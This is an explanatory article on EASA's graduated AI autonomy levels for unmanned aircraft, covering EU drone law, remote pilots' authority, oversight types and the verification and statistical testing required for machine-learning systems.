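# Graduated autonomy levels for unmanned aircraft with remote operators

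## Background: remote pilots, automation and assurance levels

Graduated autonomy levels are grades that a regulator gives to machines based on how much they may decide without a person's approval. The higher the grade, the more thoroughly the builder must verify the machine before it flies. Aviation regulators are still developing these schemes. The most explicit one comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts aviation rules for the EU. It grades a system by how much authority remains with its "end user", the person who works with it in operation. In a cockpit the end user sits next to the machine, but a drone's end user is on the ground, connected by radio, and may be watching several aircraft at once.

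### The aircraft and the people responsible for it

An unmanned aircraft system (UAS) consists of an aircraft with no pilot on board and a control and monitoring unit, the equipment used to steer and watch it remotely. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), the EU's main law on drone operations, calls the data connection between the two the command and control (C2) link. Cameras and parcels count as payload, a term the Commission uses only for equipment that plays no part in controlling the flight.

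The UAS operator is the person or company that runs the operation, such as a delivery firm, a fire brigade or a farmer with one quadcopter. The remote pilot is the person who controls or monitors the flight. The farmer is probably both, while the delivery firm employs pilots. *Frequently Used Terms*, a glossary from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, defines the remote pilot as someone whom the operator charges with essential duties and who "manipulates the flight controls, as appropriate". The最 phrase "as appropriate" allows for a pilot who hardly touches them. On many drones, the pilot watches a map and some numbers and doesn't move a stick between take-off and landing. The Commission's list of skills for pilots of riskier flights includes managing "the unmanned aircraft flight path and automation", managing workload and, where it applies, managing handover, which means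 passing control from one ground station to another.

EU law sorts drone flights into three categories by risk. A flight in the open category needs no prior permission, but the aircraft must weigh less than 25 kg at take-off and stay within 120 metres of the surface and, with a couple of exceptions, within the pilot's sight. It may not fly over assemblies of people, carry dangerous goods or drop anything. A flight that exceeds any of these limits falls into the specific category. The operator must normally assess the risks, commonly with a method called SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment), and get the national authority's approval before flying, though a declaration is enough for a few standard scenarios. The certified category covers the transport of people, flights over crowds by certified aircraft, and the carriage of dangerous goods that could badly harm bystanders in an accident.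 Both the aircraft and the operator need certificates, and the remote pilot may need a licence. An authority can also place an operation in this category if it concludes that nothing less would control the risk.

The remote pilot's position changes most when the aircraft goes beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). Within line of sight, the pilot keeps the aircraft in continuous, unaided view and can steer it clear of people, obstacles and other aircraft by eye, even if the screen freezes. Any other flight is BVLOS, where the pilot learns about the aircraft mostly by radio and sends every instruction the same way. The standard scenarios, as EASA reproduces them, restrict BVLOS flights more tightly. An operator can declare a flight within sight of an aircraft up to one metre across over anything except an assembly of people. Beyond sight, the same aircraft must stay over sparsely populated areas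 or ground where the operator can ensure that nobody uninvolved is present.

### Automatic flight and autonomous operation

An automatic drone flies a route that the operator set before take-off. The remote pilot stands ready to take control if something happens that the drone was not programmed to handle. EASA calls this ability essential in its published FAQ. It allows automatic drones in all three categories, but does not allow autonomous drones in the open category.

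Point 17 of Article 2 of the European Commission's regulation defines an operation as autonomous when the aircraft "operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene". The United Kingdom's version of the law, in *Article 2 Definitions*, keeps the same words. The definition depends on whether the pilot can intervene, not on how capable the software is.

The definition of "autonomous" in point 17 differs considerably from what most people mean by the word, and from EASA's own plain-language answer, in which an autonomous drone uses artificial intelligence to cope with unforeseen emergencies. Under point 17, the legal status of a flight depends on the radio link as well as the software. If a survey drone that can only fly between waypoints goes out of radio range, its pilot cannot intervene, so the operation is autonomous by the letter of the definition, although the drone contains no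 AI. If a drone plans its own route with a neural network while a pilot holds a working override, the operation is not legally autonomous. An authority would probably treat a short radio dropout as a contingency and not reclassify the flight.

The definition is also yes-or-no. A pilot can intervene whether they have three seconds to react or three minutes, and a pilot with twenty aircraft on the screen can, at least in principle, intervene in any one of them. EASA's guidance for specific-category applications is slightly finer. It asks operators to describe their flight modes and gives manual, artificially stabilised, automatic and autonomous as examples. But it has no grade for an aircraft that needs approval for some decisions and makes others alone, a gap that graduated levels are meant to fill.

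### How bad a failure would be, and who decides

Aviation also already grades systems by assurance level, which is the rigour a regulator demands in developing and verifying a system. The level rises with the harm a failure could do. In DO-178C, the standard that makers of airborne software usually follow, Level A is for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe and Level E is for software whose failure would not affect safety. Higher levels call for more detailed requirements, more thorough testing, and more checking by people who did not write the code.

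Suppose a parcel drone has one function that photographs the parcel on the doorstep and another that picks a place to land when the battery runs low. If the first fails, the customer gets a useless photo. If the second fails, several kilograms of aircraft may come down on a playground. Even if the same team wrote both, it would be reckless to test the landing function as lightly as the camera function, and wasteful to test the camera function as thoroughly as the landing function unless a crash in the camera software could also disable the landing function.

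Assurance is the level of confidence that a safety measure will work as claimed, which is separate from how much safety it would add. A parachute that would slow a falling drone to a harmless speed offers a large safety gain, but an operator with no test records has little evidence that it will open. The European Commission's drone regulation uses the term "robustness" for the combination of a measure's safety gain and the level of assurance that the gain is real. Every risk assessment must state how robust its measures need to be.

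So far, nothing in the parcel example depends on who makes the decision. Suppose the landing function comes in two versions. The first marks three fields on the remote pilot's screen and waits for the pilot to choose one. The second chooses a field itself and descends. The worst outcome in both is that the aircraft comes down on a playground, but only the first version gives a person the chance to reject a bad choice before it hurts anyone.

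A graduated scheme sets the depth of verification by both criticality, which is how bad a failure would be, and authority, which in EASA's usage is the ability to make decisions without the other team member's approval. The EU's drone law deals mainly with criticality. Its minimum list of factors for ground risk consists of population density, assemblies of people, the size of the aircraft, and whether the flight is within or beyond visual line of sight. Only the last factor relates to the human's part in the flight, and it concerns what the pilot can see, not who makes decisions such as choosing the landing field.

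In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that assurance effort for AI should match both the safety risk and "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system". It explains this most clearly for AI tools that aviation organisations use in their own work. Such a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need it if people rely on that output in safety-related work without such a check.

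However, a remote pilot can have full authority on paper while the operation relies almost entirely on the software, as when the pilot approves every suggestion within half a second. EASA warns in the same paper that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A scheme that lowers the burden of proof because a person approves each decision therefore assumes that the person has the time and information to disagree. If that person is connected by radio, the scheme also assumes that the link works.

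### Earlier scales of automation

The practice of grading a machine's authority is much older than machine learning in aircraft, and it began with remote control. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater machines that included a ten-step scale. At the first step the human does everything. At the next three, the computer offers options, then narrows them, then recommends one. At the fifth it carries out its recommendation if the human approves, and at the sixth it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a set time. From the seventh step the computer acts first and tells the human less at each step, and at the tenth it ignores the human.

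Moving from approval to veto is a big change over an unreliable link, though it may well be a small one for a person sitting at the machine. If the pilot's message fails to arrive, a drone that needs approval does not carry out its plan, while a drone that is only waiting for a veto does.

Sheridan returned to the subject with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). Their main change was to replace the single scale with a separate one for each of four functions: information acquisition, information analysis, decision-making and action. A machine can be high on one scale and low on another. In the cautious version of the landing function, the drone photographs the ground and ranks the fields without help, the pilot chooses one, and the drone flies the descent. A single autonomy score for that drone would not show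 that the pilot makes the decision.

In the 2000 paper, the three researchers also asked designers to consider the consequences of a wrong decision before settling how far to automate it. They thus already considered severity and authority together, but to determine how much a designer should automate. EASA asks how much proof a designer must provide once that choice is made. It still uses the older vocabulary, describing Level 0, the lowest of its AI levels, as automated information acquisition and analysis with no link to decision-making, and Level 1 as support for a human's acquisition, analysis or decision-making.

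### The EASA documents and their legal force

EASA has developed its scheme in stages since a first roadmap in February 2020. Five later documents matter here.

- December 2021: Concept Paper Issue 01. EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* gave companies an early view of what the agency might expect from AI that assists a human.
- May 2023: Roadmap 2.0. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) widened the plan from machine learning to other kinds of AI. EASA provided it "for information purposes only".
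- March 2024: Concept Paper Issue 02. This added Level 2, in which humans and AI work as a team. In the foreword EASA cautions that the paper is not yet definitive or detailed guidance.
- November 2025: NPA 2025-07. A Notice of Proposed Amendment is a formal draft of new regulatory material, and in this one EASA proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act.
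- June 2026: Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03. EASA (2026) extended the guidance to Level 3, "advanced automation", and took comments on the draft until 12 August.

None of the five is binding law. NPA 2025-07 is the furthest along. Ryan (2026) reported on 10 September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that its comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation, was still to come. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as its planned date. Slides by Waller, an EASA representative, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* show this phase of the work running to 2027, so final rules may not come for some time.

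The legal basis is weakest at the level of autonomy that drones need. NPA 2025-07 covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them, as expected from the terms of reference for the rulemaking, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which take Issue 02 as their basis. At Level 3, EASA expects operations in which the human may be "either remotely present, or not present", but guidance for that level exists only as a consultation draft of a paper that would not be binding even in its final form. EASA also did not develop the earlier guidance around drones. The use cases in Issue 02 include landing guidance, automatic taxiing and flight path prediction for air traffic control, and its table of contents lists drones only as something for an aerodrome to detect.

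EASA's concept papers are not binding, but EASA can make their content binding on a particular company through a special condition. This is a requirement written for one certification project when an aircraft has a novel feature that the existing rules do not cover. By 2023, EASA was already applying its first two concept papers in this way. Many drones in the specific category, however, fly with a national authority's approval of the operation and no certificate for the aircraft, so the concept papers cannot become binding on them through a special condition.

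The AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024. It applies to aviation indirectly, through an article that amends the Basic Regulation, the statute on which EU aviation safety rules are based. In its 2023 roadmap, written while the Act was still a proposal, EASA expected later aviation rules, including rules for unmanned aircraft, to introduce the Act's requirements. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which is meant to simplify the AI Act's implementation, also amends the Basic Regulation. For now, the binding text for drone operators is Regulation 2019/947, which has three categories and a yes-or-no definition of autonomy.

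## How the European scheme grades a machine's authority

EASA's grades run from 1A, where software only improves what a person sees, to 3B, where the machine operates with no person involved. EASA (2024) sets out the grades in Concept Paper Issue 02, which is non-binding guidance, and asks companies seeking approval for a system containing machine learning to choose a grade and justify the choice. The paper defines Level 3 only in outline.

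### Authority and the four kinds of oversight

EASA sorts AI-based systems by how authority is divided between the system and its end user. Authority here means the ability to decide without the other's approval. For example, the pilot has authority over a landing if the drone needs the pilot's approval to land, but the drone has at least some of that authority if it is allowed to land without approval.

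EASA began with the four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separated. It then distinguished software that helps a person perform one of these functions from software that performs it automatically, a distinction it took from a research project called HARVIS. Finally, it divided automatic functions by how the end user can intervene in them.

- **Directed:** The end user can monitor everything the system does, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action.
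- **Supervised:** The end user can still intervene in every action, but the system makes some decisions and carries them out fairly independently. Both keep a shared picture of the situation.
- **Safeguarded:** The end user oversees the operation and, after an alert, can override selected decisions and actions where safety or security requires it.
- **Non-supervised:** No end user takes part, so nobody can override anything.

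Together with the two kinds of support, these make up the six levels in Issue 02.

| AI level | EASA's name for it | What the system does | Authority of the end user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Supports the acquisition or analysis of information | Full |
| 1B | Human assistance | Supports decision-making | Full |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | Directed decisions, automatic actions | Full |
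| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decisions and actions | Partial |
| 3A | Safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decisions and actions | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B | Non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decisions and actions | Not applicable |

The pilot's "full" authority at 2A fits awkwardly with EASA's definition. A 2A system may begin a landing that nobody has approved, if the pilot can stop it. Under the definition, the system has then made a decision on its own. EASA evidently treats being able to reverse a decision as equivalent to being able to approve it. The two are less equivalent when the veto has to travel by radio, as with the veto step on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

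EASA also describes each kind of oversight as a "capability" of the end user, so a pilot who approves everything without looking still has full authority under the scheme. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations". An applicant could classify a system correctly under Issue 02 and still be unable to show that the role is realistic.

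### One inspection drone at every level

Suppose a company inspects road bridges with a drone, and a remote pilot controls it from a van nearby.

Level 1A includes anything that improves the information the pilot receives, from sorting it to predicting where the drone will drift next. For example, a neural network might draw a box around anything in the live video that looks like a crack. If the boxes matter only for the customer's repair report, EASA's guidance probably doesn't apply, because it covers safety-related and environment-related uses. But if the network also outlines cables, and the pilot uses those outlines to decide how close to fly, it affects the safety of the flight.

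At level 1B, the software helps a person choose between courses of action, which it does not do at 1A. For example, when the battery is running low, it may show the pilot three places to land. EASA requires only two options, as when a pilot accepts or amends a radio frequency that the software has proposed. The software may also leave some options out. This seems generous, since a pilot is unlikely to choose a landing site that isn't shown, but EASA still counts it as support because the pilot makes the final selection.

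At 2A, the software chooses the field and begins the descent while the pilot watches, ready to stop it. In EASA's own cockpit example, an AI-based system decides to land when the aircraft reaches decision height, the point on an approach where the crew must either continue to the runway or climb away. The pilot can overrule the system and go around. EASA also assigns 2A to systems that carry out a person's decision, such as one that sets up the aircraft for an approach.

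If the pilot taps one of the three fields and the drone flies itself there, the system could be 1B or 2A. The machine implements the pilot's choice, which suggests 2A, but EASA notes in the same passage that a Level 1 system may also act automatically and that this is not relevant to the classification. The level probably depends on which part of the drone does the flying. 1B seems right if a conventional autopilot handles the descent, because the AI has then only suggested fields, while 2A seems right if a trained model handles it.

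Compared with 2A, a system at 2B has taken over some authority to decide, shares an understanding of the situation with the pilot, and can redistribute tasks with the pilot as they go. If the wind rises halfway through the bridge inspection, the drone might reorder the remaining spans, drop one and tell the pilot what it has changed. The pilot might put the dropped span back, then take over the search for a nearby helicopter and leave the camera to the drone. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew, which discusses strategy with the human pilot in ordinary language. A drone that rewrote its plan without telling anyone would not be a collaborator in this sense, even if the pilot could still stop it.

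At 3A, the company buys eleven more drones and puts one person in an office in charge of all twelve. Each drone plans its inspection, flies it and lands. When one of them reports a failing motor, the supervisor ends that flight. This is close to EASA's example of 3A, in which an operator (a person, not a company) supervises a fleet of drones and ends the operation of one aircraft when alerted.

The step from 2B to 3A is the largest in the scheme. EASA calls the ability to intervene in every decision or action a "strong prerequisite" for Level 2. The fleet supervisor lacks this ability and can override only where safety requires it. Their authority also depends on an alert. If the landing software misclassifies a canal as a car park with high confidence, it may not raise one, and the supervisor will have no reason to look at that drone. An alert from a separate monitor would therefore be more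 useful than one from the software that made the mistake.

At 3B, the company no longer assigns a supervisor to the drones that leave their hangars each morning. In Issue 02, EASA separates 3A from 3B solely by whether an end user is in the loop, and says it will refine this boundary later. For now, a supervisor with twelve drones and a supervisor with twelve hundred would both be at 3A, although the second could hardly supervise any particular flight.

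Level 3B resembles autonomous operation in EU drone law, but the two don't match exactly. A waypoint drone out of radio range counts as legally autonomous but has no AI level. The 3A fleet is harder to classify legally because its supervisor can intervene in only some decisions.

Some pilots object to levels well below 3B. The European Cockpit Association, which represents airline pilots, told the training publisher Halldale that humans "must remain the sole decision-making authority". According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the association also cautioned against rules that could be read as granting operational authority to AI. Taken literally, this position would rule out 2B, where the end user has only partial authority, and perhaps 2A as well. The association was speaking about civil aviation in general, where there is usually a crew on board to keep that authority. The same principle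 would rule out the entire business of a company that wants one person to manage twelve drones.

Aviation professionals as a group were less categorical in a survey that EASA published in September 2025, giving eight hypothetical uses of AI an average acceptance of 4.4 out of 7. About two-thirds rejected at least one of the eight. Their main concerns included the limits of AI performance, accountability, data protection and possible effects on safety.

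### Rules for choosing the level

When several levels apply to an AI-based system, EASA assigns the highest, considering everything the system can do. The bridge drone may highlight cracks, suggest landing sites and land itself during one flight. Automatic landing makes the system at least 2A, even if pilots land by hand on nine flights out of ten.

EASA also tells developers to begin with the end user's high-level task, such as landing the drone, and warns them against dividing the system into small functions. During a descent, software might correct the drone's position fifty times a second without the pilot approving or seeing the corrections. If the developer classified these corrections separately, they would look like 3B. EASA regards this as over-classification, because functions that nobody expected the end user to oversee would raise the level.

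Taking the highest level pushes the grade up, while starting from the broad task tends to keep it down. The grade therefore depends heavily on how the developer describes the task. A pilot who can abort the flight seems to be in charge if the task is "inspect the bridge", but the software may be making the only decision that matters if the task is "choose where to land with a failing battery". EASA gives no test for deciding which functions are too minor to count and which are too important to leave out. It does require adequate justification for the level chosen, and it tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt. A workable test might be whether a competent pilot would expect a say in the decision. Pilots don't want to approve motor corrections, for example, but most would want to approve a landing in a school field.

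The classification covers only systems with at least one machine-learning model, and it excludes tasks done entirely by a person or by conventional software. A drone with a hand-written route planner could replan a whole flight without human approval and still have no AI level. The level therefore grades only the part of an aircraft's independence that comes from a trained model.

In many drones, a trained model supplies information and a separate program makes the decision. Suppose a neural network estimates the distance to obstacles, and a conventional program uses the estimates to steer around them. If the developer treats both as one system, that system avoids obstacles automatically, which points to Level 2 or higher. If the developer treats the steering program as a separate subsystem, the network only supplies information, which suggests Level 1A. But Level 1A assumes that the information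 goes to an end user, and here it goes straight to another program. The physical danger is the same under either classification, because a bad estimate can steer the drone into an obstacle. The rule about doubt favours the higher level, but a developer with an incentive to see no doubt could probably argue for the lower one.

The level helps determine which verification objectives apply during development. These rules do not give a machine permission to act, and the level does not settle whether a drone may fly over a particular town or whether society wants machines to make a given decision. Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong makes a similar point in the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026). He argues that an air taxi may be able to calculate a new route in mid-flight without clearly having the authority to take it. Yi wants aviation to define the authority under which intelligent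 machines operate, in addition to certifying them. EASA's levels offer a vocabulary for that discussion, but writing "3A" on an application does not give a developer anyone's consent to the design.

### A fixed level for a changing role

Under Issue 02, a system's AI level is static and reflects the highest capability the system offers, whatever mode it is in. EASA contrasts this with automation scales, in which the level can change between phases of flight or after a failure.

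The bridge drone stays at 3A all day, which may seem odd because the human's authority over it goes from full to limited. Near traffic, the pilot in the van steers by hand. On the way to the next bridge, the drone flies itself and the pilot watches. In the evening, the pilot goes home and the office supervisor adds the drone to the fleet.

The level does not change with the mode because developers verify software before the flight. If the same software will land the drone both with and without a pilot watching, the developer has to verify it thoroughly enough for landings that nobody watches. A level that changed with the mode would also tempt developers to claim a low grade because an attentive pilot is present most of the time, even though the few flights without one may well be the dangerous ones.

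The rule has two drawbacks. First, if the developer treats all the functions as one AI-based system, the crack highlighter takes on the level of the fleet functions, although its own role has not changed. A developer could avoid this by splitting the product into separate systems, and might do so just for the paperwork, without an engineering reason. Second, the rule ignores differences between customers. Suppose one company always assigns a pilot to each aircraft, while another runs a fleet. If both companies' versions contain the fleet mode, both would probably be classed as 3A under the full-capability rule. The first company would benefit from a version without that mode.

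More seriously, a static level doesn't help the crew during a flight. A supervisor who takes over a drone needs to know whether it will wait for approval before it descends, and can't learn that from the label "3A". EASA itself expects roles to shift while the label stays fixed. In its description of safeguarded operation, it says the end user may revert to full or partial authority, depending on events and on the concept of operations, the document in which an applicant describes how people will use the system. EASA wants the scenarios in that document to include degraded modes in which the AI does not perform as expected. An applicant could use these scenarios to record who decides what in each phase, including every handover.

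The fixed level therefore suits an aircraft whose authority changes, as long as everyone reads the level as a maximum. It sets the most authority the machine will ever have, and so the most the developer will have to prove. It does not describe the human's job on a particular flight.

A drone's level is hard to determine when its radio link fails. If a trained model then chooses the landing site, the pilot is on duty but cannot intervene. This could be a degraded mode of a 2A system, since the operation has an end user, or it could be 3B, since nobody can override the machine for those few minutes. Issue 02 does not resolve this. If EASA applied its rule about doubt strictly, a large share of drones with a learned emergency landing function would be placed at the top of the scale, even though they may never use it.

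### What Proposed Issue 03 changes

EASA left Level 3 largely undeveloped in Issue 02 and returned to it in Proposed Issue 03. EASA still called this a proposed issue in its paper for the September conference, after the consultation had closed, so the guidance described below is a draft and may change.

The first addition is Level 0, for AI that has no link to decisions and does not interact directly with an end user. At the bridge company, this might be a model that archives the day's vibration recordings. If the pilot starts to consult the model's output during a flight, the system moves to Level 1.

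*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post published the day after the draft, gives a fuller account of the draft's opening chapters. It is a second-hand summary for non-experts, so its wording may be looser than EASA's. According to the post, EASA separates the levels by asking first whether a person is directly in the loop, then who makes the decision, and then how much authority the AI has. The first question alone can't rank a system, because a Level 0 archive and a 3B aircraft both lack an end user. They are at opposite ends of the scale because only the aircraft makes decisions.

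In the draft, EASA also extends the scheme to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge. Some drones that had no AI level under Issue 02 would therefore get one. According to the blog post, traditional programs with hand-written rules still fall outside the scheme, so the old waypoint drone and the hand-written route planner would stay ungraded.

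According to the post, the human is still mainly responsible at Level 2B, while at Level 3 the AI has full authority to make and carry out decisions. At Level 3A, a human safeguards the system from a distance and can step in when alerted, which EASA calls remote oversight. In delegated oversight, also described in the post, an independent technical system replaces the human overseer. According to the post, EASA designed both to meet Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective human oversight.

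Under remote oversight, the person is explicitly not expected to follow every flight and normally waits for an alert, as EASA's fleet example had implied. This is a more honest description than one in which a single person continuously monitors twelve drones, but it makes the alert a safety function in its own right. Whoever approves such an operation needs evidence that alerts will come when they should, early enough for a person to act, and not so often that the supervisor stops taking them seriously.

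### Physical distance and supervisory distance

EASA's phrase "remotely present" describes Level 3 clearly enough for airliners, where moving the pilots to the ground would be a radical change. It is confusing for drones because their pilots already work remotely.

Physical distance is how far the person is from the aircraft. Supervisory distance is how removed the person is from the machine's decisions, and it grows as the machine makes more decisions before the person learns of any, and as the person becomes less able to change them.

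A pilot who steers the bridge drone by hand from twenty kilometres away is physically distant but has almost no supervisory distance, because they make every decision about the flight and have full authority. If the only AI on board outlines cables in the video, the system is at level 1A. A lone pilot who rested in an airliner's cockpit while an AI-based system flew, and who took over only when an alarm sounded, would be a metre from the controls but at a large supervisory distance. That arrangement fits EASA's description of safeguarded operation. The fleet supervisor is distant in both senses, which is perhaps why the two kinds of distance are easy to confuse.

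Issue 02 supports this separation. None of EASA's four definitions of oversight refers to where the end user is. EASA uses "a pilot in the cockpit" as its example of an end user when it explains the boundary between 2B and 3A and the limited oversight at 3A. EASA's September paper likewise describes Level 3 by "limited or no real-time human end-user intervention" and doesn't mention location. It would therefore be wrong to put a hand-flown drone at Level 3 just because its pilot is on the ground, and EASA very likely doesn't intend that.

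The wording still matters, because applicants will have to use it. A cautious developer who is unsure how to read "remotely present" might follow the instruction to assume the higher level. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Since a "remote pilot" in EU law may merely monitor a flight, a company could give its fleet supervisor that title and then claim the full authority that people associate with a pilot. EASA could prevent both mistakes in the final version by defining remote oversight according to when the person intervenes and stating that the person's location does not decide the level.

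Physical distance still affects whether a person can use the authority that the level gives them. For example, two systems at 2A, one in a cockpit and one in the bridge drone, might both land automatically unless the pilot objects. The cockpit pilot can look out of the window, feel the aircraft sink and take the controls. The drone's pilot sees a slightly delayed image of only what the camera is pointing at, and the command to stop has to travel back over the C2 link. EASA assigns both systems the same level and credits both pilots with full authority.

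Issue 02 calls for information to reach end users in an understandable form and "with appropriate timing", so an applicant with a remote pilot must also show that the timing allows for signals to travel in both directions. If the drone takes four seconds to descend from its last safe height, and the pilot needs six to receive the picture, understand it and send a veto, the pilot cannot intervene in that landing. During the descent, the pilot has less authority than a fleet supervisor with a working stop button, even if the application describes the system as 2A.

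## How authority and failure severity set the depth of verification

EASA sets out a long list of objectives, each describing something the developer should build, document or prove. In Chapter D of Issue 02, EASA determines which objectives apply from the system's AI level and the assurance level of the item (a single piece of software or hardware) that contains the trained model. EASA words every objective with "should" because Issue 02 is guidance.

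Authority and failure severity are largely separate criteria. EASA notes that even a Level 1A system could be safety-critical. If the bridge drone's software fails to outline a cable for the pilot, the drone may crash, even though the software makes no decisions. The software's developer therefore has to verify the outlines thoroughly, but has little to prove about how the human and the machine share decisions.

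### What more authority adds

EASA sorts the objectives by AI level. Some apply at every level from 1A to 2B, some from 1B upwards, some from 2A upwards, and some only at 2B. As the machine gains authority, each level therefore keeps all the objectives of the level below and adds more.

Every developer must meet a few objectives, because the AI level and the assurance level can't be determined without them. The developer identifies the end users and the skills they need, describes how the human and the machine share the task, justifies the AI level, and carries out the safety assessment that leads to the assurance level. EASA seems to keep this principle in Proposed Issue 03. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the developer completes the opening analysis of safety, security and ethics in full for every application.

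The objectives at the top of the range are about teamwork. The system should support shared situation awareness (HF-03, where HF stands for human factors) and be able to change who does which task, or accept such a change from the human (HF-09). EASA uses these abilities to distinguish collaboration at 2B from the levels below. The bridge drone's developer would need a display of the wind, battery and route estimates behind the current plan, and a way for the pilot to take over a span and see that the drone has dropped it. The developer would also need evidence that this works, perhaps from simulator sessions in which the pilot starts with the wrong idea of how much battery is left.

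Several other objectives make sense only if the machine contributes to the decision. Under HF-05, the system should recognise a poor strategy, propose a better one and respond properly if the human rejects it. Under HF-06, which covers abnormal situations, it should share its diagnosis, including the root cause, along with its plan and the likely consequences.

More surprisingly, HF-07 states that the system should detect poor decisions by the end user in a time-critical situation, then alert and assist them. If the pilot steers towards a field and horses walk into it, the drone has to predict where the pilot is steering it, detect the danger and send a warning early enough to be useful. A developer might well need another trained model to do this, and that model would need its own verification.

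### What more severe failures add

For each assurance level, EASA specifies whether the applicant should satisfy an objective with independence, should satisfy it, or may choose whether to satisfy it. In aviation software practice, independence means that someone other than the author checks the work.

The same approach is familiar from conventional software. DO-178C has 71 objectives for Level A, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D. The objectives that Level C adds to Level D include statement coverage, which requires the tests to execute every statement in the code. If they miss any, the developer has to find out why.

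Statement coverage provides very little information about a neural network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. A network could therefore pass a coverage test even if it mistook every pond for a lawn. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, companies that would have to produce the certification evidence.

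A developer also can't trace a weight in the network to a requirement, as they could with a line of code. EASA therefore adds a new kind of evidence called learning assurance. It is meant to give confidence that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements, generalises to new data and is robust.

### Learning assurance along the W-shaped process

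Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and verification coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, making a W. Suppose a developer is building a landing-site selector for the bridge drone, using a network that scores patches of ground in the camera image.

The developer starts with the requirements for the whole drone, such as never landing within ten metres of a person, and works out what the network has to do to meet them. EASA expects safety, security, functional and operational requirements, including one for detecting inputs that differ from the training data. The developer then defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the network is designed to work. For the selector, these might be a height between 20 and 100 metres, daylight, no snow and one particular camera. These limits must trace back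 to the conditions in which the company will fly. If the company works through the winter, it must either collect snowy images or stop using the selector in snow.

The developer then collects images that cover the operational design domain, checks that the labels are right, and divides the images into sufficiently independent training, validation and test sets. Dividing them at random would be a mistake because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so training a network on one and testing it on the other would overstate its performance. Dividing the images by flight is better, and dividing them by region is better still if the drone will fly in regions the developer never photographed.

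For the training stage, EASA wants the developer to document the choice of model, the measures of robustness and the cost function, which sets the penalty for each kind of error. For the selector, approving a playground should carry a far larger penalty than rejecting a good field. The developer should also show that the training process is reproducible and, under objective LM-04, provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which are numerical limits on how much worse the network may perform on new data than on its training data.

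The developer then verifies the trained model by measuring its performance on the test set, testing it against each requirement, and checking that it is stable across the whole operational design domain. The developer also tests its robustness in adverse conditions, such as glare or a dirty lens for a camera. Finally, the developer compares the generalisation bound with the test results.

Developers then often shrink the model to fit on the drone, by removing connections or storing its numbers less precisely. This may move the score for a patch of ground from just under the safety threshold to just over it. EASA wants the developer to identify every such change and verify that it has not harmed the model. The software and hardware that will run the model also go through ordinary development assurance.

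The developer repeats the tests of performance, stability and robustness on the drone's own computer, then tests the model together with the software around it. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers can't check whether the installed model is faithful to the trained one by examining individual items, so they have to check after integration. If the company later switches to a cheaper processor, the earlier approval doesn't carry over automatically, and someone has to analyse the effect of the change and decide which objectives to revisit.

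EASA also wants the system to monitor its inputs, outputs and confidence in flight, and to record the results. The developer sets thresholds in advance for checking whether the design assumptions still hold. If a third of the images in service are darker than anything in the test set, the test results are weak evidence of how the system performs on those flights.

### The number of trials behind a small probability

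Measuring rare failures by flying the selector and counting its mistakes takes an impractical number of trials, although this method would be much simpler.

If the selector has a probability p of choosing a dangerous site in any one trial, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

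To show that the failure probability is below 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. At a hundred test descents a day, that would take more than eight years. If the selector fails once, the requirement rises to about 474,000 trials. Regulators expect catastrophic failures on large airliners to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight with one aircraft.

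The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and camera images usually aren't. Suppose the developer has 300,000 images from 300 flights, a thousand from each. If the images from one flight all succeed or fail together because they share the same light and terrain, the developer has only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 100. If the correlation between images from the same flight is only 0.1, a standard correction from survey sampling gives an effective sample of about 3,000 and a bound of about 1 in 1,000. The correction is only rough when there are no failures, but it indicates how much correlation can reduce the effective sample.

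Adding more images won't fix this if they come from the same flights or leave out a condition the drone will meet. Simulation can easily supply unusual conditions, but if the simulator renders water poorly, a million simulated ponds may all mislead the developer in the same way. The developer also has to keep replacing the test images, because retraining the network after each failure and testing it again on the same images gradually fits it to the test.

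DO-178C mostly avoids the need to measure a tiny failure rate by requiring evidence of how people developed and checked the software. Learning assurance takes the same approach but relies more on statistics, because nobody wrote down the model's behaviour.

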